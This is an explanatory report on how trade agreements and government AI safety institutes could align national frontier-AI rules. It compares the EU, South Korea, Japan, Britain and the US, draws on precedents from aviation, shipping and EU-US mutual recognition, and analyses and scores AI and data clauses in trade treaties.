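# Aligning national AI safety rules through trade agreements and AI safety institutes

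## Why national AI rules differ and what it means to align them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence country by country, while the companies that build the most capable systems sell the same system almost everywhere. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A company that offers one in Paris, Seoul, Tokyo and London has different duties in each city. Trade negotiators and AI safety institutes are trying to bring those duties closer together. The negotiators write clauses on AI into treaties, and the institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, try to agree on how to test.

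The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade treaties, considers these differences a trade problem. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), by WTO staff, warns of regulatory fragmentation, especially for small and medium-sized businesses. A large developer can hire lawyers in four capitals, but a ten-person firm that builds a product on that developer's model probably can't.

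### One model under four regimes

The European Union has the strictest of the four regimes. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by use into four levels of risk and bans nine practices at the highest level, according to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*. Frontier models also fall under separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for regulators or for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

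These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces them. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

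So far the office has used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, according to press reports summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The European Commission also announced that an amending law had postponed a large part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates.

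South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it is binding, but its duties are lighter and its penalties far lighter. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, puts transparency first among a foreign company's concerns. The company must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and may have to label output that people could mistake for reality. Developers of very large models must also identify, assess and mitigate the models' risks. The criteria for this duty include training that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. The EU's Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations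 would exceed the EU threshold but not the Korean one.

Penalties differ even more. The EU's labelling rules, in force since August, are much like Korea's, but a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or roughly $20,000. Korea's science ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except where AI has caused serious harm such as loss of life. The ministry described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", as quoted in a critical analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

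Companies are still unsure what Korea's AI law covers. By late September 2026, the law's help desk had received 461 online questions, nearly half of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). This uncertainty makes the law hard to compare with other countries' rules, including those on loan decisions. Korea's list of "high-impact" uses includes loan assessment (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation, 2025), and the EU's high-risk list includes credit scoring. But the lawyer Kang Ji-won told a Seoul seminar in November that a bank that builds its own loan-screening AI might claim to fall outside the Korean law, because it provides the customer with a loan and keeps the AI in-house (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang did not endorse that reading and wanted the government to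 rule it out. Until it does, foreign officials can't be certain how much the two lists overlap.

Japan chose to promote AI, largely for economic reasons. It had low rates of AI adoption and investment, and its lawmakers deliberately avoided strict rules that might hold development back, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The AI Act that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 has no monetary penalties (White & Case, *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*), and the guidelines that followed in December 2025 are voluntary (Clifford Chance, 2026). In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government conceded that the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025, and repeated its aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

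The same plan lists cyberattacks in which AI finds and exploits a system's weaknesses on its own, which is very close to a risk the European Commission names. Japan and the EU seem to disagree less about the risks than about whether legal penalties are the right response this early.

Britain has no general AI statute, and the United States has no federal law on frontier models, though some states have passed their own. In both countries, developers give government institutes access to their models by agreement. Companies anywhere can also adopt voluntary documents. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, singled out two that trade agreements could take up: the G7's code of conduct for AI and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.

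Trade also explains part of the European approach. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, sees the AI Act as essentially product-safety law. The Act stops member states from adding their own national restrictions unless it authorises them. The EU was partly trying to protect its single market from its members' own rules, a problem Japan and Korea did not have.

### What "aligning" can mean

Trade officials use several terms for bringing rules closer together, and each refers to a different kind of agreement. Bicycle helmets are a simpler example than AI models. Suppose countries A and B both want cyclists to survive a crash. Country A requires a helmet to protect the head in a fall of two metres. Country B tests helmets from one and a half metres but allows less force to reach the head.

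Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or firm meets a rule. For a helmet, a laboratory drops a sample onto a steel anvil, measures the force inside and issues a certificate. Countries can align either the rule or the assessment without aligning the other.

Harmonisation means that A and B adopt the same rule or technical standard, such as the same drop height and force limit. The manufacturer then designs one helmet for both markets. At least one government has to change its law, and if either later wants a tougher limit, it must either get the other's agreement or let the rules differ again.

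Under equivalence, A keeps its two-metre rule but also lets in helmets that meet B's rule, because A's officials have studied that rule and concluded that such helmets protect heads about as well. A makes this judgement itself and can withdraw it, and B does not have to accept A's helmets in return.

Mutual recognition has a narrow form and a wide one. In the narrow form, the two countries accept each other's conformity assessments, so a laboratory in B can test helmets against A's rule and A will accept the certificate. The manufacturer still has to satisfy both rules but saves the cost of a second laboratory. In the wide form, each country admits any helmet that is lawful in the other, and the two rules can remain different. This takes a good deal of trust, because shops in both countries may fill up with helmets built to whichever rule is cheaper to meet.

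Harmonisation, mutual recognition and equivalence all have AI counterparts. The EU's AI Act harmonises rules among its member states. Meltzer proposed new trade commitments, including agreements to recognise each other's conformity assessments and AI audits, which is the narrow form of mutual recognition. He also proposed a duty to base domestic AI rules on international standards, which would push countries towards harmonisation. Equivalence requires somebody to match one country's code (a written set of safety or security practices for AI developers) with another's, provision by provision. The resulting table, with the gaps marked, is called a crosswalk.

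Unlike a helmet, an AI model often changes after it leaves the laboratory. At the Seoul seminar that 김 covered, the parliamentary researcher Jeong Jun-hwa pointed out that a model which was sound when its developer supplied it can become faulty through later training or updates. Jeong was speaking about liability, but the same point applies to certificates. Any government that accepted a foreign certificate for a model would need to know which version the laboratory had tested and what sort of update should trigger a new test.

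### What a trade agreement adds

A government can grant equivalence or accept foreign test results without a treaty, but a promise to do so is harder to take back if it is in a trade agreement. A trade agreement is a treaty whose parties give each other better trading terms than they give other countries, usually through lower tariffs and easier access for services. Many recent ones have a digital trade chapter, which sets rules for business done by sending data across borders. A digital economy agreement is a stand-alone treaty that covers similar topics, along with matters such as electronic contracts and AI.

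Meltzer described typical trade commitments as letting data flow across borders and not forcing companies to store it locally. A source-code clause bars governments from demanding software source code as a condition of market access. All of these have exceptions for legitimate public goals such as privacy and consumer protection. Few of these clauses mention AI, but they affect AI companies directly, because a company that sells access to a model from servers abroad depends on data crossing the border. Some clauses do name AI, such as those in the agreement between New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and they focus mainly on cooperation.

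How much any clause is worth depends first on its verb. Compare two invented clauses on helmets:

- "Each Party shall accept test certificates from laboratories that the other Party has designated."
- "The Parties shall endeavour to cooperate on the safety of bicycle helmets."

If a customs officer in A turns away a helmet with a valid certificate from B, A has broken the first clause. It is hard to imagine what would break the second, because a government can claim to have endeavoured after holding one meeting. Phrases such as "recognise the importance of" and "may consider" are even weaker.

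The force of a clause also depends on how it can be enforced. When a government believes another has broken a binding clause, it first asks for consultations. If talks fail, it can usually take the case to a panel of arbitrators. A government that loses is expected to change the offending measure, and if it refuses, the winner may withdraw trade benefits, for instance by raising tariffs. The process is between governments, so an AI developer with a grievance normally has to persuade its own government to bring the case. Negotiators can also make a clause sound binding by using "shall" but exclude its chapter from dispute settlement. No other party can then enforce the clause, so in practice it is non-binding.

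### Aligning rules and aligning tests

AI safety institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone building a weapon. They report the results to ministers, developers and sometimes the public, but they usually cannot ban a model or fine anyone. Korea's law provides for such an institute, as CSET noted, but leaves enforcement to the science ministry. The EU's AI Office is unusual because it can both evaluate a model and penalise the company that made it. Some of these bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

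Two countries can use the same test but set different rules. For helmets, countries A and B might use the same anvil, dummy head and sensor but set different limits for the force. For AI, two institutes might run the same hacking evaluation on a model and get the same score, but one government might order the developer to add safeguards while the other does nothing.

Two countries can also adopt identical rules and reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose both governments require developers, in the same words, to assess and reduce the risk of serious cyberattacks. One country's institute gives the model a single attempt at each task with its safeguards on, while the other's allows fifty attempts, supplies hacking tools and turns the safeguards off. The model may then look harmless in one country and dangerous in the other, in which case harmonising the legal text would have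 achieved little.

Trade clauses mainly affect rules and whether one country accepts another's certificates, while joint work by institutes affects how people measure. Mutual recognition of AI audits needs both, because a government has little reason to accept a foreign audit unless it trusts the method behind it. Even the strictest regime, the EU's AI Act, still falls short on this. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results independently.

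No single kind of evidence can settle whether trade agreements or AI safety institutes can align national rules. Arguments and precedents from other industries help in judging whether common rules are worth having. Treaty texts show what governments have promised each other, and trade statistics can show whether trade grew afterward, but not easily whether the promises caused the growth. Legal analysis shows what a government may demand of a foreign developer without breaking its trade obligations. Comparing codes shows how far written duties overlap, but little about what developers do in practice. Joint tests show whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model. The record of existing institutes helps a government decide whether to fund its own, and diplomatic events show how well safety cooperation holds up when governments use trade as a bargaining chip.

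## Arguments for and against common rules, and lessons from other industries

Governments and companies argued about common rules for trucks, medicines and radio equipment long before they did so for AI, and the arguments have changed little. Those older industries also have results to study, which AI mostly doesn't have yet.

### The case for common rules

Companies complain most about cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* (2011), a briefing for US lawmakers, repeats a trade association's account of an American maker of light trucks. The company never exported one model because its design broke a European rule on exterior edges that had no American counterpart. To adapt a later model for Europe, the company used 100 unique parts, spent an extra $42 million on design and development, and assigned 130 more people to the work. The changes made the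 truck no safer. A trade association will naturally pick a striking case, but differing rules can raise costs in this way.

An AI developer's duplicated costs are mostly for documents, tests and legal advice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited third parties certify AI systems, and predicts that firms will save money if one certificate counts in several countries. The saving would matter most to small firms, since it is probably minor compared with what frontier developers spend on training. But repeated testing can be useful, because two regulators who test the same model in different ways may find different faults.

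Governments may also undercut each other. If one country relaxes its rules to help its AI companies, its neighbours have a reason to relax theirs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) raises the concern that companies would then respond mainly to market pressure and cut corners on safety. Strict rules can also spread. The paper notes that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy policy to keep their access to the European market, and that the EU's data protection law has influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. A market as large as the EU can raise standards elsewhere in this way, but companies are more likely to leave out a small country with strict rules.

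A country can regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer a cyberattack from someone who used a model built elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even within the country that adopts it. Such cross-border harm is a good argument for common rules on dangerous capabilities, but a weak one for common rules on uses such as loan decisions, where most of the harm stays within the country. Common rules for civilian AI would also miss part of the danger. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions recurring across its sample.

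### The case against them

Countries differ in income, circumstances and taste, so the best rule for one may be a poor rule for another. A country with very few doctors might sensibly accept a diagnostic AI that a country with many would reject. Trager and colleagues accept this point and ask only for common minimum standards, starting with threats to public safety, where they think governments' interests overlap most. That answers much of the objection, but they also say their scheme could cover algorithmic bias, where governments disagree about what counts as fair.

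The Congressional Research Service reports that some academics go further and welcome competition between regulators, because it disciplines governments and lets each place find the rule that suits it. The EU and South Korea are now running something like an experiment, with similar labelling duties but very different fines, and other governments could learn from the results in a few years. They will learn much less unless someone measures compliance the same way in both places, so this argument for different rules also supports common measurement. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, where one failed experiment can also hurt neighbouring countries.

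Early agreement can also preserve a bad rule. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups, warned in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that such agreements tie countries' standards together and make them harder to improve. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested licences for AI models trained with more than, for instance, 10²⁴ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times that figure, and Korea's is a hundred times. If governments had put the 2023 figure into a treaty, they might now be licensing many ordinary models.

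A fixed threshold can also miss capable models as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms account for most of that fall, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need roughly 10²⁴ two years later, and would fall below the EU's threshold despite having the same abilities. Trager and colleagues want a standards body that regularly revises its thresholds to keep up with better algorithms, but Ho and colleagues point out that international standard-setting tends to be slow.

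Common rules may favour the companies and states with the most influence over writing them. A few private organisations hold much of the expertise on frontier models, and Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern". Two of the twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft. Large states also have an advantage, because consensus decisions tend to favour them in practice. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable timber, limits capture by giving environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. Defenders of common rules can also argue that separate rules favour large companies too, since they can best afford to comply with many sets of rules.

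### Ten countries, one standard

Suppose ten countries each have their own AI code and want a developer who follows any one of them to be able to sell in all ten. If they recognise each other's codes in pairs, they need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 agreements, dividing by two because each agreement covers two countries. If they all adopt one shared standard instead, they need ten national decisions. For twenty countries, the figures are 190 agreements and 20 decisions.

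Nine agreements would be enough if recognition passed from one partner to the next, because all the others could sign with one central country. Governments don't usually allow this. The *Memorandum of Cooperation on Mutual Recognition of Internet-of-Things Security Schemes* (2026), signed for Japan by its trade ministry, METI, rules it out for Japan's and Singapore's cybersecurity labels. Japan doesn't have to recognise a Singaporean label that a product got through Singapore's deal with a third country. Otherwise Japan would in effect be accepting the labels of every country that has such a deal with Singapore.

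When each pair of the ten countries has its own agreement, a country that tightens its code has to review its nine agreements, and the other 36 don't change. If a new kind of model forces all ten to rewrite their codes, all 45 agreements need work. Under a shared standard, a country that wants a tighter rule has to persuade the other nine, and then all ten adopt the new version. If it fails, it must either keep the old standard or leave and negotiate with the group from outside.

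As a middle course, each country can keep its own code and match it to one common reference text. Ten countries then need only ten crosswalks, and a country that changes its code has to redo only one. This method is less accurate than matching codes directly, because two codes that each match the reference loosely may match each other badly.

| Arrangement | Setting up | Adding an eleventh country | One country changes its rule | All ten have to change |
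|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition in pairs | 45 agreements | 10 more agreements | 9 agreements to review | 45 agreements to review |
| One shared standard | 10 decisions | 1 more decision | Needs the others' consent | 10 decisions, once all agree |
| Own codes matched to a common reference | 10 crosswalks | 1 more crosswalk | 1 crosswalk to redo | 10 crosswalks to redo |

These counts overstate the advantage of a shared standard because they treat every decision as equally easy. Suppose each country has a 90 percent chance of approving a revision within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten approve is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a group that requires unanimity would probably still be using the old standard at the end of the year. An agreement between two countries has an 81 percent chance of being revised in that time, so about 36 of the 45 pairs would be up to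 date. Majority voting would speed up the group's revisions, but some governments would then have to apply a rule they had voted against.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed a scheme in which countries keep their own regulators but have to meet a common minimum. They call it jurisdictional certification, and it would work like this:

1. Regulators in the leading AI countries agree on minimum standards and help other governments build similar agencies.
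2. A group of governments founds an International AI Organization, which writes standards for regulators, AI companies and data centres.
3. The organisation audits each country. If the country has put the standards into its law and its regulator can enforce them, the organisation certifies the country. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.
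5. After some time to prepare, the organisation makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

Each government would normally prefer that another punish a rule-breaker, because punishment means losing trade. Compulsory bans change this incentive, since a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore happen unless members organised to stop it. However, the scheme depends on a few large markets. If one left, the others might drop the compulsory bans or abandon the scheme. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization rules would probably permit bans that followed agreed international standards.

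Certifying countries also helps protect company secrets, because only the national regulator needs to inspect a developer. A small country without the staff for this could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

The scheme borrows most directly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short, it can bar that country's airlines. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the organisation, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Trager and colleagues consider this a success for the model. Aircraft, engines and radar also improved over those 75 years, so it's hard to say how much the audits contributed.

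Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits governments and has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails its audit. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' controls on money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 to 76 percent. This is strong evidence that outside audits can change laws, but much weaker evidence that they reduce money laundering, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is inherently hard to measure.

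AI rules are harder to enforce at the border than rules for planes and ships. Officials can meet an airliner when it lands or a ship when it docks, but a model can reach a country as a downloaded file or as answers over the internet. The proposed ban would even cover goods whose makers used AI, and a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car part which country's model helped design it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products. Chips are easier to control, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a chip ban does little once somebody has copied the model.

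The great powers also want much the same thing from aviation, which is to prevent crashes, but their interests in AI diverge more. Trager and colleagues expect some governments to see the organisation's inspections as a way to learn about rivals' most advanced companies, and they expect the governments that host those companies to withhold information. The organisation could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see the intelligence that governments share with it. Or a government could recommend a standard without explaining why it's necessary, though other members would then have less reason to adopt it.

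A smaller group of friendly countries could start sooner and share more. Ho and colleagues warn that such a group may find it harder to bring in other countries later, and those countries may matter most for harm that crosses borders.

### Singapore's cybersecurity labels

Singapore started with a much less ambitious labelling scheme for connected devices such as smart cameras and televisions. Its Cyber Security Agency has run the scheme, which has four levels of security, since 2020. By March 2026 Singapore had signed recognition deals with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to the agency's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*.

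The deals differ considerably. Germany's label counts as Level 2 in Singapore, and Germany accepts Singaporean labels from Level 2 upwards, as OpenGov Asia reported. The British deal is not fully reciprocal. Since 1 January 2026, a device with a Singaporean label has counted as compliant with the UK's product security law, but a device that complies with British law gets only a simplified application for Level 1, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*.

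Japan and Singapore compared their requirements line by line. Japan's basic label fully meets 12 of Singapore's 13 general requirements for Level 1 and partly meets the other. Singapore's Level 1 fully meets only 7 of Japan's 16 requirements, partly meets 3 and does not meet 6. A Japanese manufacturer therefore has one requirement left to meet fully in Singapore, while a Singaporean manufacturer has nine in Japan. Mutual recognition between the two countries only shortens the application form, and a device with Singapore's highest label gets no more credit in Japan than one with the lowest.

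Neither government gave up much, which is probably why they could agree. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, either side can still block an unsafe device, and either can leave with six months' notice. The agencies promise to try to consult at least once a year, and the memorandum renews every three years, so they have regular chances to update it.

Singapore plans to raise its compulsory standard for home routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Singapore's deal with Japan qualifies routers only for Level 1. Unless the two countries' agencies amend it, a router maker that uses the Japanese route will then have to meet additional requirements to sell in Singapore.

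In October 2025, agencies from eleven countries, including Singapore and all five of its partners, held the first meeting of a joint labelling initiative. Linking eleven countries through bilateral deals would take 55 agreements. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) credits bilateral deals with "important progress" but says a joint framework would be more efficient and easier to expand. So far the members have only declared an intention to consider common requirements. The labels are good evidence that regulators can match different rules and keep adding partners. They are weaker evidence on cost, because the claim that Singapore's deals reduce testing time and expense comes from a 2024 announcement by its agency rather than from a measurement.

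### Where the EU and the United States got stuck

In the late 1990s, the EU and the United States tried narrow mutual recognition on a much larger scale, with each side accepting the other's test results. Article 2 of their 1998 agreement, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, refers to conformity with "the importing Party's requirements", so neither side had to change a safety rule.

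Even so, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans found in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (2016) that only two of the agreement's six sectors were working by 2016. These were telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected. The parts covering medicines, medical devices and electrical goods were not working, and the part on recreational boats had been out of operation since 2006.

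Companies and regulators in radio and telecoms already have a reason to cooperate, because devices from different makers have to work together and delays are expensive in supply chains that cross several borders. A medicines regulator that relies on a bad foreign inspection, by contrast, may have to answer for deaths. In its proposed rules for the agreement, the US Food and Drug Administration wrote only that it "may normally endorse" European reports, and only those from bodies it had found equivalent (FDA, 1998). With this wording, the diplomats could sign the agreement and the agency could still decline to use it. Consumer groups wanted the agency to be careful. TACD objected in particular to the part on medical devices, which it said handed public duties to private bodies abroad.

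A later deal on marine equipment, such as life-saving and fire-safety gear, began from a better position because the International Maritime Organization had already aligned American and European rules. The U.S. Coast Guard, which would have to work under the agreement, also helped the trade negotiators write it. Together they compared the two sides' requirements product by product before deciding which products to include.

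Wide mutual recognition, where each country admits whatever is lawful in the other, is much rarer. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both depend on unusually deep economic integration and shared institutions. Even in the EU, according to Pelkmans in *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services*, mutual recognition alone contributed only modestly to the free movement of goods.

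High-level forums have also had trouble getting regulators to cooperate. In 2007 the EU and the United States created the Transatlantic Economic Council, led by ministerial-level officials, partly because many companies thought that earlier cooperation had achieved little. It had met six times by the end of 2011. At the sixth meeting, the two sides agreed to avoid new trade barriers in emerging technologies such as cloud computing, and encouraged their regulators to use common principles. The council could do little more than encourage them, since the agencies answered to domestic law and politics. The Congressional Research Service listed that domestic focus among the main obstacles to cooperation. In 2021 the two sides set up another body, the Trade and Technology Council. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, from the trade-policy think tank ECIPE, urged it to extend the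 1998 agreement to machinery and electrical equipment, although the original agreement had already covered electrical goods and that part had never worked.

Rules for frontier models look more like rules for medicines than for radios. The regulator has to judge a serious risk from incomplete tests, and the public will blame it if it trusts the wrong foreign report. The EU and the United States tried again on medicines in 2017, when they revised that part of their agreement. By 2019 the Food and Drug Administration had assessed the drug-factory inspectors of every EU member state and agreed to rely on their work. This had taken two decades, and the decisive step was for one agency to check how the others did their inspections.

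## What trade agreements say about AI

Trade negotiators have included AI in treaties since 2019, but they have asked much less of governments than the American drug regulator asked of its European counterparts. The AI clauses are mostly promises to cooperate. The firmer rules that affect AI companies are in the same treaties' articles on data.

### From one mention to a whole article

The 2019 free trade agreement between China and Mauritius was the first to mention AI, according to *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, an IPS article by staff of ESCAP, the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific.

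Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. According to the summary *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, it is a stand-alone treaty that other WTO members can join. South Korea joined in 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Signed New Zealand, Chile and Singapore Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, the members "commit to the adoption of ethical governance frameworks" for AI, with principles such as explainability, transparency and fairness.

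The database uses the word "commit", which is stronger than the usual language of these clauses. ESCAP's staff found that in a typical article on AI, governments recognise that AI is important, promote internationally aligned frameworks for using it ethically, and agree to cooperate on matters such as research and commercial opportunities. A government could probably meet these terms by issuing one voluntary guideline and holding a conference.

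DEPA's general provisions are more useful than its AI article. The *Text of the DEPA* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry creates a Joint Committee of officials who decide by consensus. Each government must name a contact point and report at every committee meeting on its plans and progress in carrying out the agreement. Cooperation "may include" mutual recognition, equivalence or harmonisation, which are the main ways of aligning rules, but members don't have to try any of them. They can also leave the details to separate memoranda.

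An annex exempts four articles from arbitration, including those on data transfers and on where companies keep their computers, but not the article on AI. A member could therefore take another to arbitration over AI, even though a breach would be very hard to prove, but not over a blocked data transfer, which would be much easier to recognise.

Australia and Singapore signed a digital economy agreement in 2020 and added a memorandum on AI cooperation in 2024. ESCAP staff also list similar memoranda between South Korea and Singapore and between Australia and South Korea. Officials can write and revise a memorandum quickly, but it normally gives neither side a right to arbitration.

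Britain then signed three agreements with AI provisions, with Australia in December 2021 and with Singapore and New Zealand in February 2022. Each refers to an outside framework, either the OECD's 2019 AI principles or the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments started by Canada and France. The deals with Singapore and New Zealand also emphasise risk management, technologies that work together, and rules that don't favour one technology over another. These references give the governments a common vocabulary, but they don't set testing details for institutes, such as how many attempts a model gets in a hacking test.

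The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), the official text of Britain's deal with Singapore, shows how such treaties describe cooperation in general terms. The two governments "shall endeavour to cooperate on areas of mutual interest", and may do so through memoranda and joint projects. The treaty defines an emerging technology as one with "potentially significant application across a wide range of existing and future sectors", which clearly covers frontier models. Unlike DEPA, which stands alone, the agreement amends the two countries' free trade agreement. It has been in force since June 2022.

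### The EU's agreement with Singapore

The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore is one of the newest of these treaties. The European Union published it in January 2026, and it is now in force. The words "artificial intelligence" appear in it twice, once in a footnote.

The footnote is in the article on data flows, which bans five kinds of restriction, such as requiring companies to store data locally. A government can still impose one for a legitimate public purpose, and the footnote's examples include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" alongside cybersecurity and online safety. The restriction must not be a disguised barrier to trade or go further than its purpose requires. Singapore or the EU can therefore restrict data flows for AI safety, but neither has to adopt any AI safety measures.

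The other mention of AI is in Article 14, on cooperation, where the two sides affirm their Digital Partnership, a separate initiative from 2023, as the "key framework" for working together on AI. This in effect moves AI cooperation out of the treaty. Any dispute about the agreement can go to arbitration, but this sentence contains almost nothing that either side could contest.

Article 23, on conformity assessment, may matter more for safety testing, although it doesn't mention AI. The two sides "shall endeavour" to use arrangements under which regulators accept each other's test results, and to do the same for services "in emerging areas of mutual interest", which could include AI evaluations. However, a conformity assessment needs a rule or standard to test against. An evaluation of how well a model can hack can't show conformity until somebody sets a limit on that ability.

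### Counting the clauses

By January 2025, 16 trade agreements mentioned AI, about 2.5 percent of the world's total, according to ESCAP's staff. Asia-Pacific economies had produced 14 of them. Nine of those 14 had provisions specifically on AI, and the other five mentioned it as part of broader cooperation. Three of the nine, Britain's agreements with Australia, Singapore and New Zealand, specified which international framework governments should use.

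The EU–Singapore agreement came later, bringing the total to at least 17. Very few poor countries take part. ESCAP's staff call Cambodia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates a notable exception among the least developed countries, and describe its AI provision as at an early stage.

These counts show that more trade agreements are mentioning AI, especially around the Pacific. They don't measure how much any clause requires, because a passing mention counts as much as a detailed article.

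### Scoring the clauses

In *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, Khorana and Mahate (2026) tried to measure that legal strength in 16 agreements, signed by 50 countries in total. These are not the same 16 that ESCAP's staff counted. They include the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia. Both predate 2019, when AI first appeared in a trade agreement.

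Khorana and Mahate scored each agreement in five domains:

- data privacy
- cross-border data flows
- open government data
- data sovereignty, meaning mainly whether a government can make companies keep their computers in the country
- domestic data infrastructure, such as digital identity systems

In each domain, an agreement gets up to five points for structure (from a footnote to a whole chapter), five for location (from a side agreement to a dedicated section of the main text) and five for commitment (from "recognise" to an enforceable duty). The maximum is 15 points per domain and 75 across all five domains. An agreement gets zero points in any domain it doesn't cover.

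The scores for data flows in the CPTPP and in the China–Mauritius agreement show how this works:

| | CPTPP | China–Mauritius |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Specific article: 4 | General mention: 2 |
| Location | Dedicated section of the main text: 5 | General mention in the main text: 4 |
| Commitment | "Each Party shall allow" transfers: 5 | Parties "shall cooperate to promote" e-commerce: 2 |
| Total | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

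The two agreements differ by only one point on location but by three on commitment. Khorana and Mahate found the same pattern across their sample and concluded that agreements come to cover a topic faster than they make binding commitments on it. All 16 agreements cover data flows, for example, but only ten impose an obligation. In one of those ten, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, footnotes let each government decide for itself whether a restriction is necessary.

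Coverage also varies by subject. Twelve agreements cover privacy, seven the location of computers, four open government data and only one domestic data infrastructure. Khorana and Mahate think governments are most willing to make binding commitments where their companies gain access to a market, and less willing on public data and infrastructure. They also cite earlier research that governments avoid binding rules while a technology is new and its effects are uncertain. That would help explain why the same negotiators write "shall allow" about data and "promote" about AI.

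The scores are less precise than they look. As Khorana and Mahate quote the treaties, the phrase "shall endeavour" appears in provisions of CETA, the Australia–Singapore agreement and DEPA. Their scale gives that phrase four points for commitment, but they scored the three provisions at two, four and five. They also gave RCEP full marks for commitment despite its footnotes. A difference of a few points between two treaties therefore means little. The broad finding doesn't depend on these inconsistencies, because a duty to allow data transfers is easy to distinguish from a promise to promote e-commerce.

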